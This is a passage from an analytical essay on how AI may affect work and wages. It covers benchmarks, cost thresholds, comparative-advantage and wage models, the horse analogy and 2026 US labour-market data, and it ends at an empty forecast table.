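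One reason for the difference is that GDPval gives the AI detailed instructions, while a freelancer often has to work out what the client wants. The freelance projects also require many more kinds of specialist software. The gap between the two tests gives some idea of how much a professional contributes by turning a vague request into a clear task. Even the freelance projects are tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

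*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, taken from the US government's list of what each occupation involves. AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears Restrepo's jagged drops in pay, because workers would have time to see the change coming. It also means an office worker who retrains may find machines improving at her new tasks too. The study covers only tasks done in text, so the pump installer can't learn much from it.

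### What a usable result costs

A low success rate raises the cost of each usable result. On the freelance projects, each attempt by Fable 5 could cost up to $150. At a pass rate of 15.8%, that is up to $950 for each project a client would accept. The human freelancers charged about $600 on average, and half of them charged $200 or less. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50 per attempt, so its accepted projects cost up to $600 each. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, but these figures leave out the time someone would need to find the good results.

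A client who learned that AI is good at data analysis and bad at music could use it only for the kinds of projects where it usually succeeds, and pay far less per accepted project than if they used it for everything. So AI can cross the cost threshold for some kinds of freelance work long before it is a sensible choice for freelance work in general.

METR has tried to measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget below which an AI agent achieves more for the money and above which a person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models worked on shortening the training time of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut it from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction had taken the volunteers about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it considers that estimate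 very uncertain.

Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. A manager with $1,000 to spend on a small improvement might do well to use the best of these models, but one with $50,000 should still hire people. The trial was hard because volunteers had already found the easy improvements before the models started.

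So far, OpenAI pays for agents in addition to its researchers. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or around $600,000 over a working year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Since it pays for both, OpenAI evidently expects the agents to make its researchers more productive.

### More code than finished software

Programmers have used agents longer and more heavily than most workers, so we can look at their output as well as at test results. A 2026 study by He and colleagues examined 802 developers who were required to use AI. The number of pull requests (proposals to change a shared body of code) they authored rose to 2.09 times its earlier level.

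That is a large effect in real jobs, and it is hard to attribute to a quirk of a test. But pull requests vary in size, from a major new feature to a corrected comma. Developers who are required to use AI may also split their work into smaller pieces, because each one takes little effort to submit.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised the number of software releases, which are closer to what customers receive, by only 30%. If we compare the two figures directly, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

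Weak links are a plausible explanation, and 30% is not far below the 50% gain that Narayanan's breakdown of an engineer's job would allow. Releases may also have become larger or better, in which case counting them understates the gain. Or much of the extra code may not be worth releasing.

A 30% increase is still substantial, and few technologies have done as much for their users so quickly. But releases grew much less than code did, which matters more for the importance threshold. If people are holding releases back, the software industry depends on them as much as before.

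### Robots and physical work

All the tests so far involve only a computer, and the evidence on robots is much thinner. Clark reports that an Anthropic model, working autonomously, completed robot tasks 20 times faster than an earlier human record. He takes this as a sign that better general-purpose models will lead to better robots, without engineers having to design a special system for each kind of machine.

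If he is right, robots could improve nearly as fast as language models have, and the pump installer could lose her advantage much sooner. But an AI developer ran this demonstration, and Clark works there. Speed is also a computer's greatest advantage over a person. An installer has to work in cramped cellars, loosen rusted bolts and notice when the customer's pipes don't match the plans. Her mistakes can damage the house, and they are harder to undo than mistakes in software.

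A robot that could install pumps might still cost more than a human installer. A company can copy a translation program, but a thousand pump installations at once would take a thousand robots, each with motors that wear out. The delay between AI being able to do the work and doing it for less than a person would therefore probably be longer for pump installation than for office work.

### How near the thresholds are

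The freelance projects are the best guide to the ability threshold. Machines complete a small but fast-growing share of these whole digital assignments at a professional standard. Time horizons and FrontierMath scores measure a narrower ability, and none of these measures comes close to covering all paid work. The cost threshold varies from task to task because it depends on reliability as much as on running costs. Machines may already have crossed it for many small, easily checked tasks.

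It is harder to judge how important people remain. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing capacity and 40% of its people. The people a team would trade for software have become less important, at least to their teammates. Yet staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

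None of these studies measures the livelihood threshold, but the freelance projects suggest how machines might cross it. A typical project pays $200 for 11.5 hours of work, or about $17 an hour. If an agent could reliably deliver the same work for $50, a freelancer who matched that price would earn a little over $4 an hour.

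## Whether human work would still pay a living wage

The freelancer who earns a little over $4 an hour still has a job, and many people could end up in that position if machines learn to do everything people do. In Restrepo's model, employers pay people what it would cost to replace them with machines, which could be more or less than people need to live on.

Economists who expect human work to survive usually rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee a living wage.

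### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Suppose a machine and a person can each do two jobs:

| In one hour | Pages translated | Pumps installed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 2 | 1 |

The machine could translate five pages in the time it takes to install a pump, while a person could translate only two in the hour she needs to install one. The person and the machine's owner therefore both gain if she installs pumps and the machine translates, even though the machine installs pumps four times as fast. If a pump trades for four pages, she gets four pages for an hour's work instead of two, and the owner gets a pump for four pages instead of five.

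In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines an AI doctor that provides $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor who provides only $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of value by doing electrical engineering, it would be wasteful to use it on the patient, so the human doctor keeps the appointment.

This proves that people gain from trade compared with working alone, but not that they can live on what they earn. If a day's food and rent cost as much as 50 translated pages, an installer who earns 32 pages for eight hours' work can't cover food and rent, though she is still better off than with the 16 pages she could have translated herself. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, likewise argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

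A person's comparative advantage can also change. If engineers build robots that install 20 pumps an hour, a machine gives up only one page of translation for each pump it installs, and the human installer should retrain as a translator. Smith worries that a profession such as medicine could pass to machines and then back to people a decade later, after the medical schools have declined.

### When machines are plentiful

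Smith's human doctor keeps her patients because the compute is worth more in other uses. That protection weakens as machines multiply, because translation eventually becomes so cheap that some owners switch their machines to installing pumps. Restrepo points out that the same thing happens when a large country trades with a small one. The large country makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the example, installing a pump would then trade for translating five pages, and an hour of the installer's work would be worth 15 minutes of a machine's.

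Five pages is the best rate she could get, so plentiful machines don't leave her with fewer pages or pumps. But her pay now depends entirely on a machine's rent. She can charge $20 an hour if a machine rents for $80 an hour, but only $2 if the rent falls to $8.

Smith doesn't expect abundance to have this effect. He argues that AI would make society richer, which would increase demand for AI and keep raising the opportunity cost of using it for anything but its best use. Restrepo's model only partly supports this. When compute is the scarce input, its total value rises as the supply grows, but the value of each unit, including the one that could replace the doctor, falls and then levels off above zero.

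The cost of replacing a person therefore caps their pay. If replacing an hour of human work costs $20 and that cost halves every year, the cap after five years is about 63 cents an hour. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter objected that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that didn't switch would go out of business. A worker earning $30 an hour could then keep her job only by accepting $1.50 an hour.

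But 63 cents might buy a lot if everything else got cheaper too. Suppose the installer needs to earn $10 an hour to cover her living costs.

| Years from now | Cap on hourly pay | Living costs if nothing gets cheaper | If half of them fall as fast as the cap | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $7.50 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $6.25 | $2.50 |
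| 5 | $0.63 | $10.00 | $5.16 | $0.31 |

In the last column she is as well off after five years as at the start. If only half of her living costs fall, her pay no longer covers them by the end of the second year. So the outcome depends on whether the cost of replacing people falls faster than the price of what they need. Legal advice should get much cheaper because it is almost entirely labor, but a flat in a crowded city might not, because much of its price is the price of land.

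### Competition for land and energy

Barnett bases his pessimism on resources that nobody can make more of. He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. He treats AGI as a huge addition to labour. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c).

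If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts the wage in half, which a doubling of A would offset. But the rent on land rises about 500-fold, so an hour's pay buys a thousandth as much land as before. General improvements in technology don't help with this, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People would need technology that provides food and housing using much less land.

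Wages could also fall, as in Korinek and Suh's model, if investment can't keep up with the growth in AI labour. If a is 0.6 and AI increases the supply of labour 100-fold before anyone adds other capital, the wage falls by 84%. Barnett thinks this could happen suddenly, because the world's compute doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that quickly. He also thinks faster innovation could outweigh the effect and keep wages rising for many years.

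Barnett expects innovation to run out in the long run. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Growth must eventually reach a physical limit, but that does little to support those dates. A century of 1% growth would less than triple productivity, so his dates require either much faster progress towards the limit or a shortage that arrives well before it.

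His point about a natural minimum wage is stronger. When people do all the work, pay can't stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks until pay recovers. Machines remove that minimum, since their owners will run them for any price that covers the running costs. If a machine could do an hour's work on 100 watts, about what a human body uses, the electricity would cost 1.5 cents at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

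People need energy too, and Smith thinks the real danger is that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. As precedents, he notes that agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left households short, and that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

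Smith thinks chips will probably limit AI before energy does. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and the resources used to build one aren't those a family needs for food or heating. As long as chips are the limit, people don't have to outbid data centres for much. In case that changes, he wants laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use. These laws would keep necessities affordable and hold up wages by keeping machines scarce, but the country would lose some of what the extra machines could have produced.

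### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1983. Brynjolfsson and McAfee revived the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, and Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes them on how safe horses once seemed from technological change. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, despite the telegraph and the railways, but the internal combustion engine then reversed that growth.

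Chace writes in Forbes that 22 million horses were working in the United States in 1915 and that two million live there today. The first figure is plausible, since Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) gives 26.5 million horses and mules for that year. The second is too low. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* puts the total at 6.65 million. Chace's figure is close to the 2.4 million horses and ponies in the USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture*, but that census covers only farms.

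Few of those horses do the work horses used to do. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) classes only about 3% of the horses in its household surveys as traditional working animals. Ranching states must have a larger share of working horses, but Chace's comparison almost certainly exaggerates the fall in the number of horses and understates the fall in the work they do.

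The decline was also slow. Kilby's figures show a drop of 17% in the first ten years after the peak and 88% by 1960. That is more like the gradual spread of a technology than the avalanche Chace expects for people, though software, unlike engines, doesn't have to be manufactured one unit at a time.

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they were replaced anyway. Smith explains that their food became cheaper, but urban land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them became too valuable to use on horses. An installer whose landlord can earn more from a data centre would be in much the same position.

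Unlike horses, people can own things. If rents rose 500-fold, somebody with a small plot of land would get rich, but a tenant with no savings would be ruined, so this reply only works for people who own enough.

Unlike horses, people can also vote. Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies* quotes Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument that people would use their votes to avoid being displaced as horses were. This is the most important difference, because a majority could tax the owners of machines or ration land and energy even if its labour were worth nothing. But governments would still have to answer to voters after most income had gone to a few owners.

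A third reply is that businesses need customers. Chace himself uses it when he says that oligarchs who let everyone else starve would find their machines useless. But people without an income aren't customers, and owners can sell to one another, since an economy can produce yachts, private laboratories and more machines just as well as groceries.

### Paying extra for a person

The cap on pay assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. Suppose a machine cuts hair for $1 and a customer would pay $25 more to have a person do it. The barber can then charge up to $26, and she could still charge up to $25 if the machine were free.

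A very rich economy could support a lot of people this way. Suppose a country has 100 million workers and produces $100 trillion a year, almost all of which goes to the owners of machines. If the owners spent just 5% of that on services they insisted a person provide, it would come to about $50,000 a year per worker. Smith similarly says that rich people in such a society would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

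But the money might not be spread so evenly. A few singers can serve millions of listeners, while a carer can look after only a few patients. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay above any particular level. If far more people want to be barbers than customers want human barbers, competition will reduce the $25.

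There isn't much direct evidence on what customers would pay for human service, because machines match people in few personal services so far. Chess is perhaps the clearest case. It is more popular than ever, and audiences watch people play even though computers play far better, but few of those players make a living from it. Shoppers, however, have got used to self-checkouts, and many taxpayers have replaced an accountant with software. They mostly wanted to pay for their groceries or file a return, and didn't much mind doing it without talking to a person.

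Horses are again a useful comparison. In Maryland, owners who belong to horse associations spend about $40,000 a year on each racing Thoroughbred and $13,000 on each working horse. People evidently pay a lot for an animal that a machine could outrun, but they keep only about a quarter as many as they did when they needed horses for work.

Restrepo thinks most people would give up their preference for a human if machines were good enough. Besides his example of the tireless AI therapist, he asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a far better machine diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Surely very few parents would, because they want the child to get well and don't particularly care how the diagnosis was reached. But someone who is dying may want the company of a person who knows what it is to be afraid, and better answers from a machine wouldn't provide that. Care, live performance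 and sport therefore seem safer than diagnosis or accounting.

Tastes can also change. A child who learns mathematics from an AI tutor may grow up without wanting a human one. People might come to prefer music that no human could have composed.

### Work reserved for people

Laws and institutions can reserve a job for people even if customers would prefer a machine. Most countries already require a licence to practise medicine or law, and a church can refuse indefinitely to ordain a machine.

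How long such rules last depends partly on the reason for them. A country that requires human judges because it thinks people judge better loses that reason once machines judge better. But if it requires them because it believes only a human being should decide to send someone to prison, the reason still holds however well machines judge. The reasons for having human elected officials and priests also don't depend on how well machines could do the job, but neither occupation could employ more than a small fraction of the people who now work.

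Licensed professions employ many more people, but a rule may still require a licensed professional while letting machines do most of the work. Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes on each patient, and a new law lets a machine do the consultation as long as a doctor approves the result. If approval takes one minute, the same number of patients needs only a fifteenth as many doctors. Those doctors might earn a lot, especially if the profession limits admissions, but the others would have to look for different work.

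Legal responsibility has a similar weakness as a reason to employ people. Courts need someone to hold liable when a bridge collapses, but that can be an insured company rather than an engineer. Where the law requires a named person, the employer pays that person partly to take the blame. Customers can also buy from a country with looser rules, though this is easier for legal drafting than for childcare.

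In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar propose that the last human job will be telling machines what people want. Their example is an AI system that works out how much salt to put in each morsel of a meal. They expect this last job to end too, once computers understand people completely.

People's knowledge of their own tastes may stay useful for a long time without earning anyone a living wage. Everyone has this knowledge, so the supply is enormous, and people already reveal their tastes for free whenever they shop or choose a film. A company would also have little reason to pay for the preferences of people who can't afford its products.

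### Income without wages

Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People whose work earns almost nothing could live well on dividends, government payments or charity. Such payments could be affordable. A tenth of America's present output, shared equally, would give each person about $9,000 a year. The same share would give each person about $13,000 in the extreme Anthropic scenario for 2030, and nearly $30,000 if output reached $100 trillion. Chace dislikes the idea of a universal basic income because a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a healthy young adult, and because a society that rich should provide more than the basics.

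The purchasing power of a payment would still depend on the prices of land and energy. If demand from machines pushed up rents, a payment fixed in dollars would lose value just as wages did, while one funded by a land tax would rise with the rents.

Payments like these would also reduce the number of people who work. Few people with $13,000 a year and a home would take a job at 63 cents an hour, although some might accept less for work they enjoy, such as coaching a football team. Most people could then be out of paid work, as Chace expects, even if comparative advantage guaranteed that paid work was still available to them.

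## What jobs, pay and output show so far

In November 2026, private-sector workers in the United States earned an average of $38.10 an hour, and 4.0% of the workforce was unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. These figures do not yet show workers having to choose between a government payment and a job at 63 cents an hour.

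Those figures don't settle much by themselves, because most of the five views predict modest effects for now. Here is roughly what each implies for the years before machines can do nearly everything:

| View | Employment | Wages | Labour share | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singularity ends human work | Office jobs go first, or nearly everyone works until a sudden collapse | Office pay falls behind | Falls | Speeds up a lot |
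| Progress slows | Small changes | Small changes | Small changes | Small, temporary rise |
| People stay employed but aren't needed | Nearly everyone works | Rise, with sudden drops for some groups | Falls, eventually to almost nothing | Rises with compute |
| The hardest tasks keep human work scarce | People move to the remaining tasks | Rise where people are still essential | Fairly steady for decades | Edges up |
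| AI spreads like earlier technologies | People move to new work | Depends on whether AI helps workers or replaces them | Depends on the same thing | Small rise over decades |

Neither mass unemployment nor a surge in productivity has appeared so far. Either would have been hard to explain if AI spreads slowly or difficult tasks hold it back. Their absence is weaker evidence for those two views, because Chace also expects nearly everyone to have a job until shortly before all jobs disappear.

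### Unemployment and pay

US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later because the workforce shrank, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. About 1.04 million people left the workforce over the year, which economists attribute to retirements and tighter immigration.

Some of the 1.04 million people who left the workforce could have given up looking for work after losing their jobs to AI. But the number of people outside the workforce who say they want a job also fell, by 547,000 in November alone. Even if all 1.04 million had stayed in the workforce and found no work, unemployment would have been only about 4.6%.

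Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, or 1.09 for every unemployed person, and first-time claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in 57 years. But the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. Companies are laying off few people but also hiring few, so most people with jobs are keeping them while those who have just left university struggle to find one.

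Pay has changed little after inflation. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), so an hour's wage bought about 0.7% less. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that a broader official measure of pay, which includes benefits, rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Neither figure resembles the soaring wages in Nordhaus's simulation or the collapse in Korinek and Suh's.

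### Fewer jobs for the young

National averages could hide trouble in a small group, and the best-known evidence of this comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026.

To find out which jobs AI might affect, the three economists used exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 rated each task in the US government's list of what occupations involve by whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. A task counts fully if a language model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, and a language model could halve the time for eight of them alone and for another six with extra software, the score is 11 out of 20, or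 55%.

A high score doesn't mean that anyone uses AI in the job, or that AI would replace the bookkeeper. With AI, she might get through twice as many accounts and keep all her clients.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, a gap that had grown from 15% in July 2025. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

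The total number of jobs held by these young workers fell by about 2%, not 19%. Of every 100 in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed jobs and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 the 57 had become about 51 and the 43 about 47, for a total of 98. If the more exposed jobs had grown 10%, as the less exposed ones did, they would have numbered nearly 63. The actual 51 is about 19% below that.

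Some of those 12 missing jobs may also have moved to other occupations rather than disappeared. A graduate who becomes an apprentice electrician because she can't find office work widens the gap by both lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in less exposed ones. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, so the missing jobs amount to little more than 1% of all jobs there. Total employment at these firms grew about 6% over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew about 4%.

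The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where, according to usage records, people tended to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. One standard deviation more of this kind of use was associated with a fall in employment of about 10% at ages 22 to 25, 4% at ages 26 to 30 and almost nothing over 50. In occupations where people mostly used Claude as an aid, young workers' employment didn't fall in the same way, and employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

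Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the book learning a graduate brings to a first job more easily than it replaces experience. That is plausible, but they stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and there are several reasons for caution:

- Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI hurt educated young workers, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. It could also subtract part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at what people learn in college.
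- Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed jobs has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, and 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
- National data show much less. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

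ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and their employees are more likely than other Americans to have jobs exposed to AI. If small firms are hiring the graduates that large ones turn away, the ADP figures overstate the problem.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) try to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, using 243 million records of people's jobs and 407 million online job adverts from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. The counts come from the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

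When Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. The two effects looked equally large when estimated separately. In occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either AI or remote work, junior workers' share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025.

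The timing of the fall in junior hiring also favours remote work as the explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring, since new employees learn a good deal from sitting near experienced colleagues. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a further study, by the economist Joshua Mask, in which new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work. He found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

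Brynjolfsson and colleagues made much the same comparison in the ADP data and got a different answer. Allowing for remote work narrowed their gap only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appeared among jobs that people can't easily do from home, where the exposed jobs include bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young.

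The disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and define juniors by role, whereas the ADP study uses payrolls and defines them by age. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work also overlap so much that it's hard to separate their effects. Only two occupations suited to remote work are among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI.

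The decline in junior hiring began before ChatGPT existed, but ChatGPT could have prolonged it. The gap in the ADP data was still widening in mid-2026, long after offices had reopened, and remote work doesn't obviously explain why jobs where people hand tasks over to AI did worst. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the decline, though how much is very uncertain.

### What graduates' unemployment can miss

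Recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB. That is unusual for educated people, but Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* points out that recent graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic, and again from early 2021. The New York Fed also found that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread rapidly.

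In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause of rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. This argument is weaker than it looks, because many people without degrees do clerical or customer service work that AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap between more and less exposed occupations among those that employ few graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses the main US household survey, finds that the jobs lost in exposed occupations were those of young workers without degrees. Graduates' unemployment in exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points, but the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in them increased, and graduates' real hourly pay rose by about 2.6%.

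SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has not risen faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others. This is consistent with the ADP results, because the household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never worked in an office doesn't count as an unemployed office worker. If firms adjust by hiring fewer beginners, unemployment rates by occupation will leave out many of the people affected.

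### Other countries and freelance work

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), national studies in the United States and Denmark found no discernible link between AI and total employment. A British study found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. Researchers have therefore found signs of trouble for beginners outside the United States too.

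Freelancers felt the effects sooner, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. On one online platform, writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study, also cited in the safety report, found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%. The number of human translators may be roughly stable, as Narayanan says, but translators who depend on online clients have evidently lost work.

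### How many firms use AI

AI can't have replaced many people in firms that don't use it. The US Census Bureau found that only 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023. It later broadened the question, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with recent ones. With the broader question, the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026.

The Census figure counts every firm that uses AI, whether for one newsletter or for most of its work. The Anthropic economists' estimate that people do about 1.4% of all work with AI is a closer measure of how much work AI affects, though much less certain. If AI halved the cost of that work, the economy would save about 0.7% of its labour costs, spread over several years. National statistics could easily fail to show a gain of that size. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of annualised productivity growth for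 a single quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Firms that use AI don't necessarily earn more from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The work of checking results may cancel out the savings from many projects. Competitors may also adopt the same tools and pass the savings on to customers, in which case AI could be useful without raising anyone's profit. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it counts a company that gained a little the same as one that gained a lot.

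### Productivity and the building boom

US output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, matching the average since 1947 given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly growth varies a lot.

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This 0.7-point increase happens to equal Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate of what AI would add. But the period of faster growth includes three years before ChatGPT, and the economist Gregory Daco thinks the gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. Acemoglu's much smaller forecast could also still be right, because an extra 0.05 points or so a year would be too small to see in the data.

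Spending on AI raises output too, whether or not the AI is useful. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported equipment, construction adds $4 billion to GDP, once, because GDP excludes imports. If other firms then use the data centre to do their work with fewer people, they can produce more every year. Only this second effect is evidence of whether machines are making human labour less necessary.

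For now, the AI building boom is creating jobs. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and Reuters reported that it was also limiting job cuts elsewhere. This makes it harder to tell from unemployment whether AI is replacing workers. New jobs in construction and chip factories could offset job losses in offices, and unemployment could rise when the boom ends even if AI has replaced no one.

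### The falling labour share

Among official figures, only the labour share has moved far in the direction that people worried about replacement would expect. It fell to 53.0% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of all US income, and 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

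Much of the fall in the US labor share came too early for modern AI to have caused it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the economist Ray Perryman describes large drops after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, and a steep fall since the start of 2025. The latest fall is recent enough for AI to have played some part.

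Perryman adds that only part of the income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, and replacing them takes a growing part of output. Suppose a firm produces $100 of goods and pays its workers $60. It then buys servers that raise output to $110, but spends the extra $10 on replacing them. The labour share falls from 60% to about 55%, though pay and profit haven't changed.

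Owners have still gained. At US corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter, while labour costs per unit rose only 0.4%. Companies could be profiting from automation, higher prices or workers' weak bargaining position, and the national totals don't show which. If labour's share keeps falling at its recent pace, though, the idea that weak links keep it fairly steady will become harder to defend.

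### What these figures can rule out

AI had not generally replaced human work by late 2026. Nearly everyone in the United States who wanted a job had one, employers were looking for millions more workers, and firms in the ADP data employed more people than before ChatGPT, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economic growth was also far below the 20% a year that Nordhaus would count as a singularity. Any claim that the singularity has begun therefore has to rest, as Clark's does, on what AI can do in laboratories and on computers.

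The same figures are much weaker evidence against a sudden change later. If hard tasks hold the economy back, growth stays modest until machines can do almost all of them. Someone who looked only at the number of American horses in 1900 would have had little reason to expect engines to replace them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can still be rising shortly before they collapse.

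## Why forecasters disagree

If wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, anyone asking when machines might replace people has to rely on forecasts. The best-known forecasts range from 2027 to 2098.

Forecasters usually give a median date, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. In April 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his own median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI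 Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results it published in September 2026.

| Who answered | Event | When asked | Conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
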